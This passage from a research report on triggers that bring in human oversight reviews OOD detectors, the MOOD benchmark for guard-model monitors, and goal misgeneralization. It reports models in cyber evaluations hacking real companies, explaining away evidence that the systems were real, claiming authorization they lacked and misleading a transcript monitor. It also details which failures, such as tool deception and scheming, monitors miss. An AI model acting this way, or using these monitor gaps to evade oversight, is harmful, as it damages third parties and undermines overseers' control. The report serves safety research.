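To demonstrate the problem with features, Li and colleagues trained a small image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks. It correctly labeled 95% of images from those classes. When they used Mahalanobis distance to pick out images of dogs, the AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats' features. Fur and legs, which dogs also have, are enough to distinguish a cat from an airplane or a truck.

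Li and colleagues tested how far this problem extends to larger models. They took four classifiers trained on ImageNet-1k, a set of photos in 1,000 classes, and for each one trained a linear classifier to separate the features of familiar images from those of foreign ones. They called this linear classifier an oracle because it learned from labeled examples of the foreign images, which a real detector would not have. Even the oracle could not fully separate the two groups on the harder datasets. A vision model pre-trained on internet-scale data did better, but its oracle still fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on near-OOD images. Li and colleagues treat this shortfall as error that no feature-based method can avoid. That is slightly too strong, since a linear classifier can miss differences that a more flexible one would find, though the more flexible one would also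 need labeled foreign images.

Actual detectors did considerably worse than the oracle. Much of the gap came from features that didn't help distinguish familiar from foreign images but still counted towards the distance. Restricting Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions in feature space raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with one foreign dataset hurt performance on others, so engineers would need to know in advance what kind of foreign input to expect.

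Output-based scores also confuse label uncertainty with novelty. Many ImageNet photos show objects from several classes, so a model is unsure of the label even though the photos are in-distribution. The scores separated these photos from images unlike the training data with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 image models, with thresholds that gave false alarms on 5% of familiar images, they missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images on average. At the same false alarm rate, output-based scores for BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, missed more than 90% of the examples from two other datasets. One of these, QNLI, has a different task, but the other, SNLI, has the same task and the same three labels, so missing its examples does no harm where the model's answers are right.

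### Attempts to repair the detectors

Li and colleagues also examined several proposed remedies. Ensembles are the most natural, because disagreement among their models measures epistemic uncertainty, which is supposed to signal a lack of data. But as the models train on more familiar data, they become more certain and disagree less, even on inputs that are still unfamiliar. In a test with three image classes, adding training data made the detector worse. This reasoning holds best for simple models, like the single layer used in that test. Large networks can agree on all the training data and still disagree on other inputs, so more data need not remove their disagreement. Whether they disagree on the inputs that matter has to be tested case by case.

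Outlier exposure trains a model to be uncertain on a large set of outliers. It improved detection on most of the benchmarks with new classes, but it reduced accuracy on images with covariate shifts by more than 10% because the model had learned to be unsure about too much. An overseer would then get questions about inputs that the model could have handled before this training.

Another remedy is to add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a model on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The model put bottles and cans in that class, but not hamsters or mice, which look more like porcupines. The method works when engineers can collect examples similar to the inputs the system will receive, which is least likely for inputs nobody foresaw.

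### What the argument leaves standing

Even so, OOD detectors often work well on inputs that differ greatly from the training data, and Li and colleagues accept that pre-training on many classes generally improves them. But given the argument above, a detector can't be relied on to catch every kind of unfamiliar input, particularly near-OOD inputs.

When deciding whether to trigger a request, whether the case needs a person also matters more than whether the input is OOD. Asking which of two objects in a photo the user means can be sensible even when the photo is in-distribution. Label uncertainty is a useful signal of likely error, but not of novelty.

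Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) used OOD scores in this way in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*. They treated each step of text generation as a classification over the model's vocabulary, and measured how far the model's features lay from the point where a different token would become the most likely. The average distance over an answer predicted whether the answer was wrong. On three sets of reasoning questions and two models, its AUROC was 0.69 to 0.78, compared with 0.62 to 0.73 for perplexity. Liu and colleagues regard detecting OOD inputs and detecting wrong answers as essentially the same problem of measuring uncertainty, a view that Li and colleagues reject. The results don't settle the dispute, because the test questions weren't chosen to be unlike the training data.

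The argument about classifiers also applies less directly to language models, because predicting all kinds of text requires representing far more distinctions than separating cats from trucks. But developers often fine-tune language models to make a single distinction, such as between safe and unsafe, and the problem can return.

### The MOOD benchmark

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested whether OOD detectors help to catch misbehavior of kinds that the developers did not foresee. Companies often run a guard model alongside an assistant. This is a classifier that reads a conversation and estimates the probability that it is unsafe. Testing an existing guard model on unforeseen failures is hard, because its training data are so extensive that they may already include any failure a researcher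 thinks of. The researchers therefore trained their own guard models, on about 85,000 labeled conversations that left out certain known failures. Their benchmark, called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), then tests the models on seven kinds of failure missing from those data:

- jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training
- pretending that a missing tool exists or that a failed tool call succeeded
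- using tools secretly, for example to send a user's data to a third party
- writing insecure code
- scheming, where the assistant notes that it may be under test and changes its behavior to pursue a harmful long-term plan
- extreme flattery of the user's beliefs
- trying to control what the user does

The researchers set each threshold so that a monitor flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. They combined the guard model with a detector by adding the scores:

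*S*(*x*) = *S*<sub>guard</sub>(*x*) + *λ* × *S*<sub>OOD</sub>(*x*).

They set *λ* to the largest weight that did not lower recall on familiar unsafe conversations, so they never tuned the monitor on the failures it was supposed to find. The table gives recall for monitors based on the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2.

| Conversations | Guard model alone | With Mahalanobis distance | With Mahalanobis distance and perplexity |
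|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Average of all eight rows | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

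Feng and colleagues report that adding both detectors raises average recall from 38.8% to 45.7%. That average includes the familiar unsafe conversations. On the seven unfamiliar kinds alone, recall rises from 31.3% to 39.2%, so the best monitor still misses about six in ten. Most of the gain comes from jailbreaks, scheming and flattery. No method in the study reached 20% recall on insecure code or on either kind of tool deception.

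The guard model failed on tool deception because every tool call in its training data succeeded and was labeled "safe". It apparently learned that tool calls are harmless, and applied the same rule when the assistant lied about an error. This is the most worrying result in the table for an agent whose work consists mostly of tool calls.

Feng and colleagues trained an ensemble of five guard models and used the highest of their scores, but average recall fell slightly, to 37.1%, because the models' outputs were highly correlated. Models with the same training data and starting point tended to make the same mistakes, so their agreement was weak evidence that an input was familiar.

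### Why each detector misses what it misses

Perplexity is an average over all the tokens in a conversation, so a few surprising tokens have little effect on a long text. If a model gives each token of an ordinary conversation a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.11. If ten of 500 tokens instead have a probability of 0.01, the perplexity rises only to 1.22. In a 20-token message, ten such tokens would raise it to about 10.5. Flattery involves unusual wording throughout a reply, so it stands out, but a false claim that a tool worked may take up only a few tokens in a long, otherwise ordinary conversation.

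Averaging causes similar trouble for detectors that use features. Hofmann and colleagues illustrate this with two-token texts, where each token is a point on a plane. Familiar texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while foreign texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both averages are close to (0, 0), so a detector that uses only the average can't tell the texts apart. Their method, AP-OOD, learns which tokens to give more weight. They tested it on a model trained to summarize BBC articles, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar texts. AP-OOD missed 4.67% of foreign texts, compared with 27.84% for the next best method. The improvement was smaller on translation, where AP-OOD missed 70.37%, compared with 77.08%.

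Perplexity did badly in the same tests. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail its AUROC was 0.42, worse than chance, so the model tended to assign lower perplexity to its summaries of unfamiliar articles than to those of familiar ones. This may be partly because such models are known to summarize a CNN article with a stock sentence like "All images are copyrighted", which is easy to predict.

Mahalanobis distance has a different weakness, in that it helps less with failures whose activations resemble those of familiar inputs. Feng and colleagues plotted the internal activations of a larger guard model and found that familiar conversations lay roughly along one line, running from safe to unsafe. Adding Mahalanobis distance gave the largest relative gains for failures far from this line, although recall on insecure code still only reached 3.2%. The gains were smaller for flattery and controlling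 behavior, which lay near the line. The researchers suggest that the guard model's representations had lost distinctions that did not matter for its training data. The same thing happened in the experiment by Li and colleagues, where the classifier's training did not require it to tell dogs from cats.

The gain also depends on how many false alarms the overseer can accept. At a false alarm rate of 2%, adding Mahalanobis distance raised average recall from 44.1% to 56.3%. At 0.5%, it raised recall only from 33.7% to 34.9%. Where cases that need a person are rare, even a 1% rate sends the overseer many needless requests, so a live trigger would need a lower rate, where the detectors add least.

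### Harmless novelty

The 1% false alarm rate in MOOD applies only to familiar conversations. To measure false alarms on unfamiliar but harmless ones, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none. It flagged 10.9% with perplexity added and 98.4% with Mahalanobis distance added. An overseer using the Mahalanobis monitor would have to review nearly every Swahili conversation and would have good reason to stop reading the alerts.

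The researchers then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's data. False alarms on Swahili fell to 7.6%, while average recall on unsafe conversations stayed at 44.8%. This is encouraging for a system that asks people for input, because each answer from an overseer can supply another harmless example. Still, 7.6% is well above the 1% target, and each new language or file format could cause many false alarms at first. Adding harmless Swahili conversations could also make harmful ones in Swahili harder to detect, and the recall figure does not measure this.

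More varied training does not make detectors unnecessary either. Feng and colleagues trained each guard model on six of the seven failures and tested it on the seventh. They compared it with a group of six models, each trained on just one of those six failures. The group caught a conversation if any of its models flagged it. With the smallest version of Gemma 2, training one model on all six failures raised recall on the left-out failure from 36% to 70% for scheming, but lowered it from 17% to 8% for missing or failed tools. For insecure code, recall stayed close to zero.

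### Other detectors for language models

Two further studies from 2026 model only safe text and treat whatever departs from it as a possible threat. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) compares each prompt with about 40,000 safe ones. It uses three general-purpose embedding models to turn texts into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, and then checks where the prompt lies relative to its nearest neighbors. At a threshold that caught 95% of toxic or hateful texts, the better version of the method wrongly flagged 2% to 19% of safe prompts, depending on the test set. Standard out-of-distribution (OOD) methods mostly flagged over 90% of safe prompts.

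Those results may overstate how well the method recognizes harm. Several of the toxic datasets consist of social media posts, while the safe examples are instructions to an assistant, so a detector could do well just by distinguishing posts from instructions. The method was weaker on harmful requests that resemble ordinary ones. On BeaverTails, a set of requests for harmful content, it had to flag 78% to 88% of safe prompts to catch 95% of the harmful ones.

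The study also differs from MOOD on whether to use a fine-tuned model. Ganguly and colleagues avoid fine-tuned models, citing evidence that fine-tuning breaks up the natural clusters of texts, leaving gaps where unfamiliar inputs are harder to detect. Feng and colleagues found that Mahalanobis distance worked better on the activations of their fine-tuned guard model than on those of the original model, with an average recall of 44.8% against at most 40.0%. The two studies used different detectors and test data, so the better choice may depend on the task.

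Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, use a sparse autoencoder to re-describe each of a language model's activations as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. They sort safe texts into clusters and measure how far a new text lies from the nearest cluster, counting only the features that are most often active. Across five models with at least 8 billion parameters, the method's two versions had AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94. Yet even at a 5% false alarm rate, their recall was only 26% to 72%.

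The method had the same trouble with harmless novelty that appeared in the Swahili test. When Chen and colleagues added two kinds of harmless text not in the training data, the AUROC of the simpler version fell to between 0.27 and 0.75 across six models. For three of the models it was below 0.5, which means the detector tended to rate the new harmless texts as more suspicious than harmful ones. Adjusting the scores with 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data brought the AUROC above 0.96 on every model. But the adjusted detector had been given examples of the same harms and topics that were in the test, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would detect threats that nobody has collected yet.

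### What counts as the training data of a language model

Every detector compares an input with some reference set. For a classifier of airplanes, cats and trucks, the choice of reference set is obvious. Language models, however, learn from so much of the web that, as Shaheen and Mendelson note, the boundary between familiar and foreign is blurred. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a 2026 survey, argues that even the largest models remain limited by their training data and still encounter rare cases and unfamiliar domains. Both claims fit the MOOD results. Web text contains plenty of insecure code and lying, yet the guard models failed to flag either when their own fine-tuning had not covered it.

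The formal definition does not help much with text. Almost any long text is new in its exact wording, and its total probability shrinks with every added token, so a fixed cut-off on *p*(*x*) would mostly flag long texts. Averaging the log-probability over tokens, as perplexity does, corrects for length, but short anomalies are again diluted by the ordinary text around them.

Liu and colleagues point out that companies rarely release their pre-training text, that it is too large for anyone to compute statistics over all of it, and that a small sample can be misleading. They replaced the average training features with a point calculated from the model's last layer. In one test this gave an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.63 for an average estimated from sample data. But a single average describes very little of the training data.

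Feng and colleagues argue that post-training data is the more relevant comparison, because models learn which behavior is acceptable during post-training. On this view, an input is "unlike the training data" if it differs from the cases where the model learned how to act, and a developer who keeps post-training records can check for that.

Shaheen and Mendelson instead define the reference set by the agent's job. A company collects requests that the agent is supposed to handle, and a detector flags everything else. The company can inspect and extend this set without access to the pre-training text. It can still be unclear what belongs in the set. A detector trained on business news accepted articles about the financial results of Intel and Gateway that the dataset labeled as science and technology. Accepting them was reasonable, since they were as much about business as technology. With a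 set of 150 narrowly defined kinds of request, the smaller Gemma 2 model's AUROC fell to 0.74, which Shaheen and Mendelson attribute to features too coarse to distinguish the kinds.

For the agent with the old test records, a sensible reference set would be past deletions that an overseer approved. A detector built on this set could flag a new type of command or an unusual table. But if nothing in the agent's input mentions that another firm uses the records, the request will match the approved deletions and the detector won't flag it.

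## New situations that look familiar

Deleting the shared test records needs a person's decision but looks routine, so the agent will probably act as competently and confidently as usual. If no file it reads mentions the other firm, a detector that checks only the agent's input cannot help, and the agent would have to look for more information. The input may also mention the fact that changes the right action only briefly, such as in a one-line comment in a long description of the database. Or the agent may process the comment but keep no trace of it in its internal state. Some proofs about asking for help avoid these problems by assuming that similar situations call for similar actions.

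### Differences that the internal state leaves out

Many triggers read the model's internal state and not the input itself. Let *φ*(*x*) be the state that the model computes from input *x*. The trigger's score is then

*s*(*x*) = *g*(*φ*(*x*))

for some function *g*. Confidence, the entropy of the output and Mahalanobis distance between features all take this form. If two inputs *x* and *x*′ produce the same state, they get the same score whatever *g* is. If *x* is a routine deletion and *x*′ would delete shared records, the trigger stops both or neither.

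Two inputs rarely produce exactly the same state, but a similar limit holds when the states overlap. Let *P* be the distribution of states in cases that need a person, and *Q* the distribution in cases that don't. For any trigger that reads only the state,

recall − false alarm rate ≤ TV(*P*, *Q*).

TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The inequality holds because recall and the false alarm rate are the probabilities that *P* and *Q* give to the same set of states, and the total variation distance is the largest possible gap between two such probabilities. If the distance is 0.1 and the overseer accepts a false alarm rate of 1%, no detector can exceed 11% recall.

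The image classifier that could not tell dogs from cats had kept only the information its training required. We expect similar gaps in agents that learned from a narrow set of tasks, although this argument does not establish how often models lose differences that matter.

### Goal misgeneralization

An agent misgeneralizes its goal when it keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) distinguishes this from a capability failure, where the agent does nothing sensible. Langosco, Koch and colleagues argued that goal misgeneralization may be more dangerous, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes. It can arise when training is varied enough to teach robust skills and another goal correlates with the intended one during training but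 not afterwards. Both conditions are common, and agents often learn the other goal because it is simpler.

Their main example uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through randomly generated levels to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and nothing else scores. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the right-hand end of the level. It had apparently learned to move right, which earned full reward in training.

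Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, but this fix requires a developer to think of moving the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a more general remedy, a training objective that minimizes the agent's worst shortfall from the best achievable reward. In theory, this objective rules out goal misgeneralization, while maximizing average reward does not. In simple grid worlds, training methods based on it were more robust, though they did not always find the ideal policy. The software that generates the training levels would still have to be able to produce one where the coin has been moved.

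### Asking for help in CoinRun

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a CoinRun agent could avoid the mistake by asking for help. The researchers trained one agent on levels with the coin at the far right, and an expert agent on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever it asked for help, the expert chose its next action. The agent was not penalized for asking, but the researchers compared methods of deciding when to ask at equal request rates.

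They began with five measures of uncertainty about the next action: the probability and the logit of the most likely action, the probability and the logit of the action the agent picked, and the entropy over all actions. They took the thresholds from the training levels. For example, the agent might ask for help when its highest probability was below the 20th percentile of the values recorded in training.

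The agent got the coin more often with any of the five measures than without help, and no measure was significantly better than the others. But the agent asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. It rarely asked when it reached the coin in the middle of a level, even though the coin's position was what had changed since training. One explanation Trinh and colleagues offer is that the agent became uncertain because the level did not end at the wall as usual. An agent with the same flaw that deletes records would ask for help only after deleting them.

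The researchers then tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that learns to map familiar inputs close to a central point and scores new inputs by their distance from it. It barely improved on the uncertainty measures when given the raw images, possibly because a coin takes up so few pixels. It did better when given the agent's internal features, but the researchers found no correlation between its requests and the appearance of the coin.

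Asking at random, with a fixed probability at each step, clearly beat the five uncertainty measures and did about as well as the anomaly detectors. Random requests are spread throughout a level, so the expert can often step in before the agent passes the coin. The uncertainty measures did better than never asking, but this shows only that the expert's help is useful. A trigger must also beat random requests before we can conclude that it asks at good moments.

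Trinh and colleagues tested how much better a trigger could do by training two policies on the test levels, which a real trigger would not have access to. Each policy chose between the agent's action and the expert's at every step.

| What the policy read | Share of steps on which it asked, coin visible | Share of steps on which it asked, coin not visible |
|---|---|---|
| Raw images | 11.4% | 0% |
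| The agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

Both policies did far better than every other method, and even better than the expert playing alone. The policy that used raw images consistently requested help when the coin appeared in the middle of the level. The policy that used the agent's features tended to request help near ledges instead of tracking the coin. Many of the coins happened to lie near ledges, and the expert could guide the jump there.

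Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not capture the coin, which would explain why every trigger that used them failed to react to it. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. Asking for help near ledges worked so well that the policy had little to gain from information about the coin, even if the features contained some. Training a classifier to tell from the features whether a coin is in view would test this more directly. The earlier CoinRun experiments suggest that the features may contain some information about the coin. When Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the far right in training, their agents missed displaced coins less often than an agent that could not see coins would have.

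*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot tasks. This time each request carried a penalty. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random again beat more sophisticated methods in several. Simple confidence scores significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments, so Deep SVDD's advantage in CoinRun does not hold for tasks in general.

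Danesh and colleagues also trained policies on the test conditions. In 15 of the 19 environments, policies that could read the raw observations did better than those that had only the agent's internal features or outputs. They suggest that an agent trained only to do tasks alone does not acquire useful, easily extracted information about its own uncertainty. That fits the argument about missing representations, though internal features can be good enough in some environments. The experts were programs, and people may not give equally good help.

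### Familiar questions with one detail changed

Language models learn from far more varied data than game-playing agents do, but they can also mistake a new case for a familiar one. Researchers test for this by altering a well-known question so that the memorized answer is wrong.

A popular riddle asks how a cowboy can ride into town on Friday, stay three days and ride out on Friday. The answer is that Friday is the horse's name. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second "Friday" to "Monday", so the answer is just that Monday is three days after Friday. They made 30 such pairs and put each question to nine models ten times. The models got 84.9% of the original riddles right but only 50.7% of the altered ones. In 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles, the models used the inventive reasoning that only the originals needed.

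The 100 human participants showed the opposite pattern, answering 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered versions correctly. However, the researchers excluded answers to riddles that participants already knew, so the comparison does not show how well people do on altered versions of riddles they know.

To check for memorization, Fascendini and colleagues gave the models the first 40% of each original riddle and asked them to continue it. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The more closely a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. This is a problem for detectors that look for unfamiliar inputs, because a question that nearly matches a memorized text tends to look especially familiar. Perplexity, for example, would be low on every word except those around the change.

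Three studies from 2025 found the same pattern in earlier models:

- Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, tested eleven models on 25 classic logic puzzles and 149 altered variants. The best models were nearly perfect on the originals and much worse on the variants, often because they confidently repeated a memorized solution.
- *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) simplified 97 puzzles until their answers were obvious. All the models did much better on the harder originals, and some of their wrong answers followed the original solution almost exactly.
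- *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) subtly changed the conditions of 158 elementary problems. Scores often fell by more than half, and by more than 60% for some of the best models, including DeepSeek-R1.

More reasoning is only a partial remedy. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, it did not seem to help with the altered problems. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found that prompts for more structured thinking reliably improved the results but did not close the gap. Newer models also had mixed results in *BrainBench* (2026), a test of commonsense questions with misleading features. Extended thinking raised accuracy by 3.3 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, but it lowered Opus's score by 20 points on one type of trick question. The nine models in the riddle study answered without extended reasoning, so the study may understate what they can do.

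### Noticing and explaining away

A wrong answer to an altered riddle isn't enough to show whether the model missed the change or noticed it and gave the familiar answer anyway. Anthropic's investigation of the four incidents in which its models broke into real systems gives better evidence, because the company could read the models' reasoning and replay the runs from chosen points. The models were doing security exercises and had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. As the runs went on, the models came across more and more signs that the systems they had reached were real.

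Anthropic's explanation changed as it learned more. In July, its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It said the instructions had led the models to believe, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated. A post on the forum LessWrong, *claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals*, responded that people need to think more carefully about what a model believes when its reasoning is motivated.

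In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) revised the explanation, attributing the models' behavior to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, which favored interpretations of the evidence that justified continuing. The company also said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote.

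The main evidence of bias comes from a test in which fresh copies of a model saw the outputs the original had received during its run, one at a time and without the earlier context. Fresh copies of Claude Mythos 5 judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly treated only about 1% that way, treated 72% as part of the simulation, and did not address the question for the other 27%. For an internal research model, fresh copies judged 66% to be signs of a real system, compared with 31% for the original during the part of its run when it was considering whether the internet was real.

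This comparison somewhat overstates the bias. The researchers asked the fresh copies directly whether each output looked real, while the original model had to raise the question itself. The fresh copies also hadn't read the false statement about internet access, which gave the original model a legitimate reason to doubt ambiguous signs. But Mythos 5 should have given that statement less weight as contrary evidence accumulated. Instead, it tended to take new signs of reality as proof of how elaborate the simulation was.

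Mythos 5 was also more likely to admit a risk early in the run. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to its plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By action 250 of nearly 1,900, the share had fallen to about 15%, and it later stayed near zero for a long stretch. A trigger based on the model's stated doubts would therefore have been most likely to work near the beginning, before most of the evidence had arrived.

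Acknowledging the risk did not reliably change what Mythos 5 did. In one set of replays, Anthropic added clearer signs that the system was real just before the model committed to its plan. The model then said that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. An explicit statement that the system was on the public internet, however, stopped it from continuing by the original route. A company therefore can't count on the model to ask for human input when it has doubts. A separate rule that stops the model whenever it expresses such a doubt would have worked better in these replays.

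Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, without considering that a real target might change what it should do. In replays, it questioned in its reasoning whether it had permission only 1.5% of the time. When Anthropic asked whether it was authorized, it said yes in 75% of cases. When Anthropic then asked who had authorized it, and whether the authorization covered a real company's systems, it always admitted that it had no permission.

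### Detectors that read the model's reasoning

Biased reasoning can also mislead a detector that reads it. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts after the fact, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. When researchers showed it only the actions and their results, it flagged about 50%. Removing the reasoning does not always help, though, because the monitor would probably have missed the research model's incident if the model had not written about the harm it was causing.

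Claude Code's automated check would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic suggests that the research model's run may have looked too much like an ordinary security exercise, which the check had instructions to allow.

Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Mythos 5's reasoning explicitly described the environment as simulated at 234 actions, but at 44 of them the translation indicated that it was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tools can produce false explanations. If the translations are right, the model's internal state distinguished the environment from a simulation even though its written reasoning did not. That would be the opposite of the explanation proposed for CoinRun, and a detector that reads the internal state might catch cases that someone reading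 the reasoning would miss.

### Giving models a way to stop

Some models tried to stop, or stopped readily when given an easy way to. In one replay, Anthropic told the research model that it could end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment made the task impossible. The model always ended the task within four turns of losing its original target. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort after making its target unreachable, but the command failed because of another configuration error. It tried to give up seven more times during the run.

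Training may also have made Mythos 5 less willing to stop. Of the two versions Anthropic trained, the one it released lacked some tasks that reward a model for accepting failure when it meets a legitimate obstacle, and its training penalized unnecessary clarifying questions. Anthropic now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, a version with more tasks of this kind averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. That result does not show what effect the penalty on questions had.

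Later models did better in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two later models took such actions only when they had correctly concluded that the environment was simulated. Anthropic warns that the absolute rates are probably too high, because its automated tester tried to provoke bad behavior.

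### Whether larger models escape the problem

The argument about missing representations has less force against large language models, at least when the important fact is in the input. The CoinRun agent learned only what helped it win one game, whereas a large language model has to predict all kinds of text, so it probably represents more of the world. Two results partly support this. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 recognized most of the signs of a real system, so the model could tell the difference. In the riddle study, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 91% of the time overall and reasoned literally on the large majority of altered riddles.

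But a model can represent a difference without acting on it, as Mythos 5 did. Greater capability did not always help with the riddles, since Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the two largest drops in accuracy. Fine-tuning can also weaken distinctions that a model made earlier, as may have happened in the guard models that treated dishonest tool use as safe.

A richer internal state also contains more harmless differences, like the change to Swahili that set off the Mahalanobis detector, and a detector has to distinguish these from the differences that matter. In CoinRun, the raw images contained the coin, but Deep SVDD made little use of it. A policy that read the same images picked out the coin because it had been trained with rewards on the test levels, where the coin's position mattered.

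Anthropic's test with fresh copies suggests a way to supply some of that knowledge. A company could show each new output to a fresh copy of the model and ask a specific question, such as whether the system is real or whether anyone outside the company uses these records. The fresh copy would not be committed to the original model's plan. However, someone has to think of the question in advance, and the output has to contain the answer. The test also gives little evidence of how often a fresh copy would raise a false alarm by mistaking a simulation for a real system, because Mythos 5 reached the real internet by about action 30 and nearly all the outputs tested came after that point.

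## Confidence, and why it can stay high far from the training data

The simplest trigger is a confidence threshold: the system requests human input whenever the model's confidence falls below it. This catches a new situation only if confidence falls in time, and in the CoinRun experiments it mostly fell after the agent had already passed the coin. Part of the difficulty is that low confidence can reflect two different kinds of uncertainty.

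### Doubt from ignorance and doubt from chance

A model asked whether a fair coin will land heads should answer 50%, and more training would not improve that answer. This uncertainty is called aleatoric because it comes from chance in the world. The same model might also answer 50% when asked whether a certain table holds test records, but that uncertainty is epistemic, meaning it comes from a lack of knowledge, and reading the table's documentation would resolve it.

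Only epistemic uncertainty is a sign of novelty. A model that has seen millions of coin tosses still can't predict the next one. An agent that stopped whenever its total uncertainty was high would keep asking its overseer about a server it had used every day but that fails at random, even though the overseer couldn't predict the next failure either.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) also counts ambiguity in a request as aleatoric, because more training would not remove it. But the user can remove it, so "irreducible" here means irreducible for a model that has only the request.

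A single probability doesn't show whether a model's doubt comes from novelty or ambiguity. Comparing several models can separate the two in principle, but most confidence signals for language models mix them.

### Reading confidence from a language model

Token probabilities come with every answer the model generates. The probability of an answer *y* with *T* tokens, given a prompt *x*, is the product

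*p*(*y* | *x*) = Π<sub>t</sub> *p*(*y*<sub>t</sub> | *x*, *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>t−1</sub>).

If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the answer has a probability of 0.36, their product. The product becomes very small for long answers, so engineers often take its *T*-th root, where *T* is the number of tokens, which here gives 0.71. This signal is flawed because it also measures uncertainty about wording. An agent may put nearly all its probability on deleting one particular table but split it among a dozen ways of saying so, which lowers the score of each.

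Engineers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works even when the company that runs the model hides its token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that, for models trained to follow instructions, the stated percentage is sometimes better calibrated than the token probabilities. But it changes with the wording of the prompt, and it depends on both whether the model is uncertain and whether it reports that uncertainty accurately.

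In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had models judge their own answers. After a model answered a question, the researchers showed it the question and the proposed answer and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. They called the probability that the model assigned to "(A)" P(True). Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) mostly stayed close to 50% and was poorly calibrated. Worked examples improved its calibration, and showing the model five of its own answers to the same question helped it pick out the correct ones, at least when answers were short. Larger models judged their answers better, up to the largest tested, which had 52 billion parameters.

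A small model's confidence can fail to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, measured P(True) for Qwen3-1.7B on 12,032 multiple-choice questions and got an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than chance. They suspect the model's reinforcement learning caused this, a possibility the next section discusses.

A probe is a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to predict whether its answer is right. It adds almost no computation to running the model, but engineers must train it on answers already marked right or wrong, so it can fail on questions unlike those in its training data.

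### Semantic entropy

The remaining method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers per question and sorted them into groups with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model decides. Semantic entropy is then

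SE(*x*) = −Σ<sub>c</sub> *P*(*c* | *x*) log *P*(*c* | *x*),

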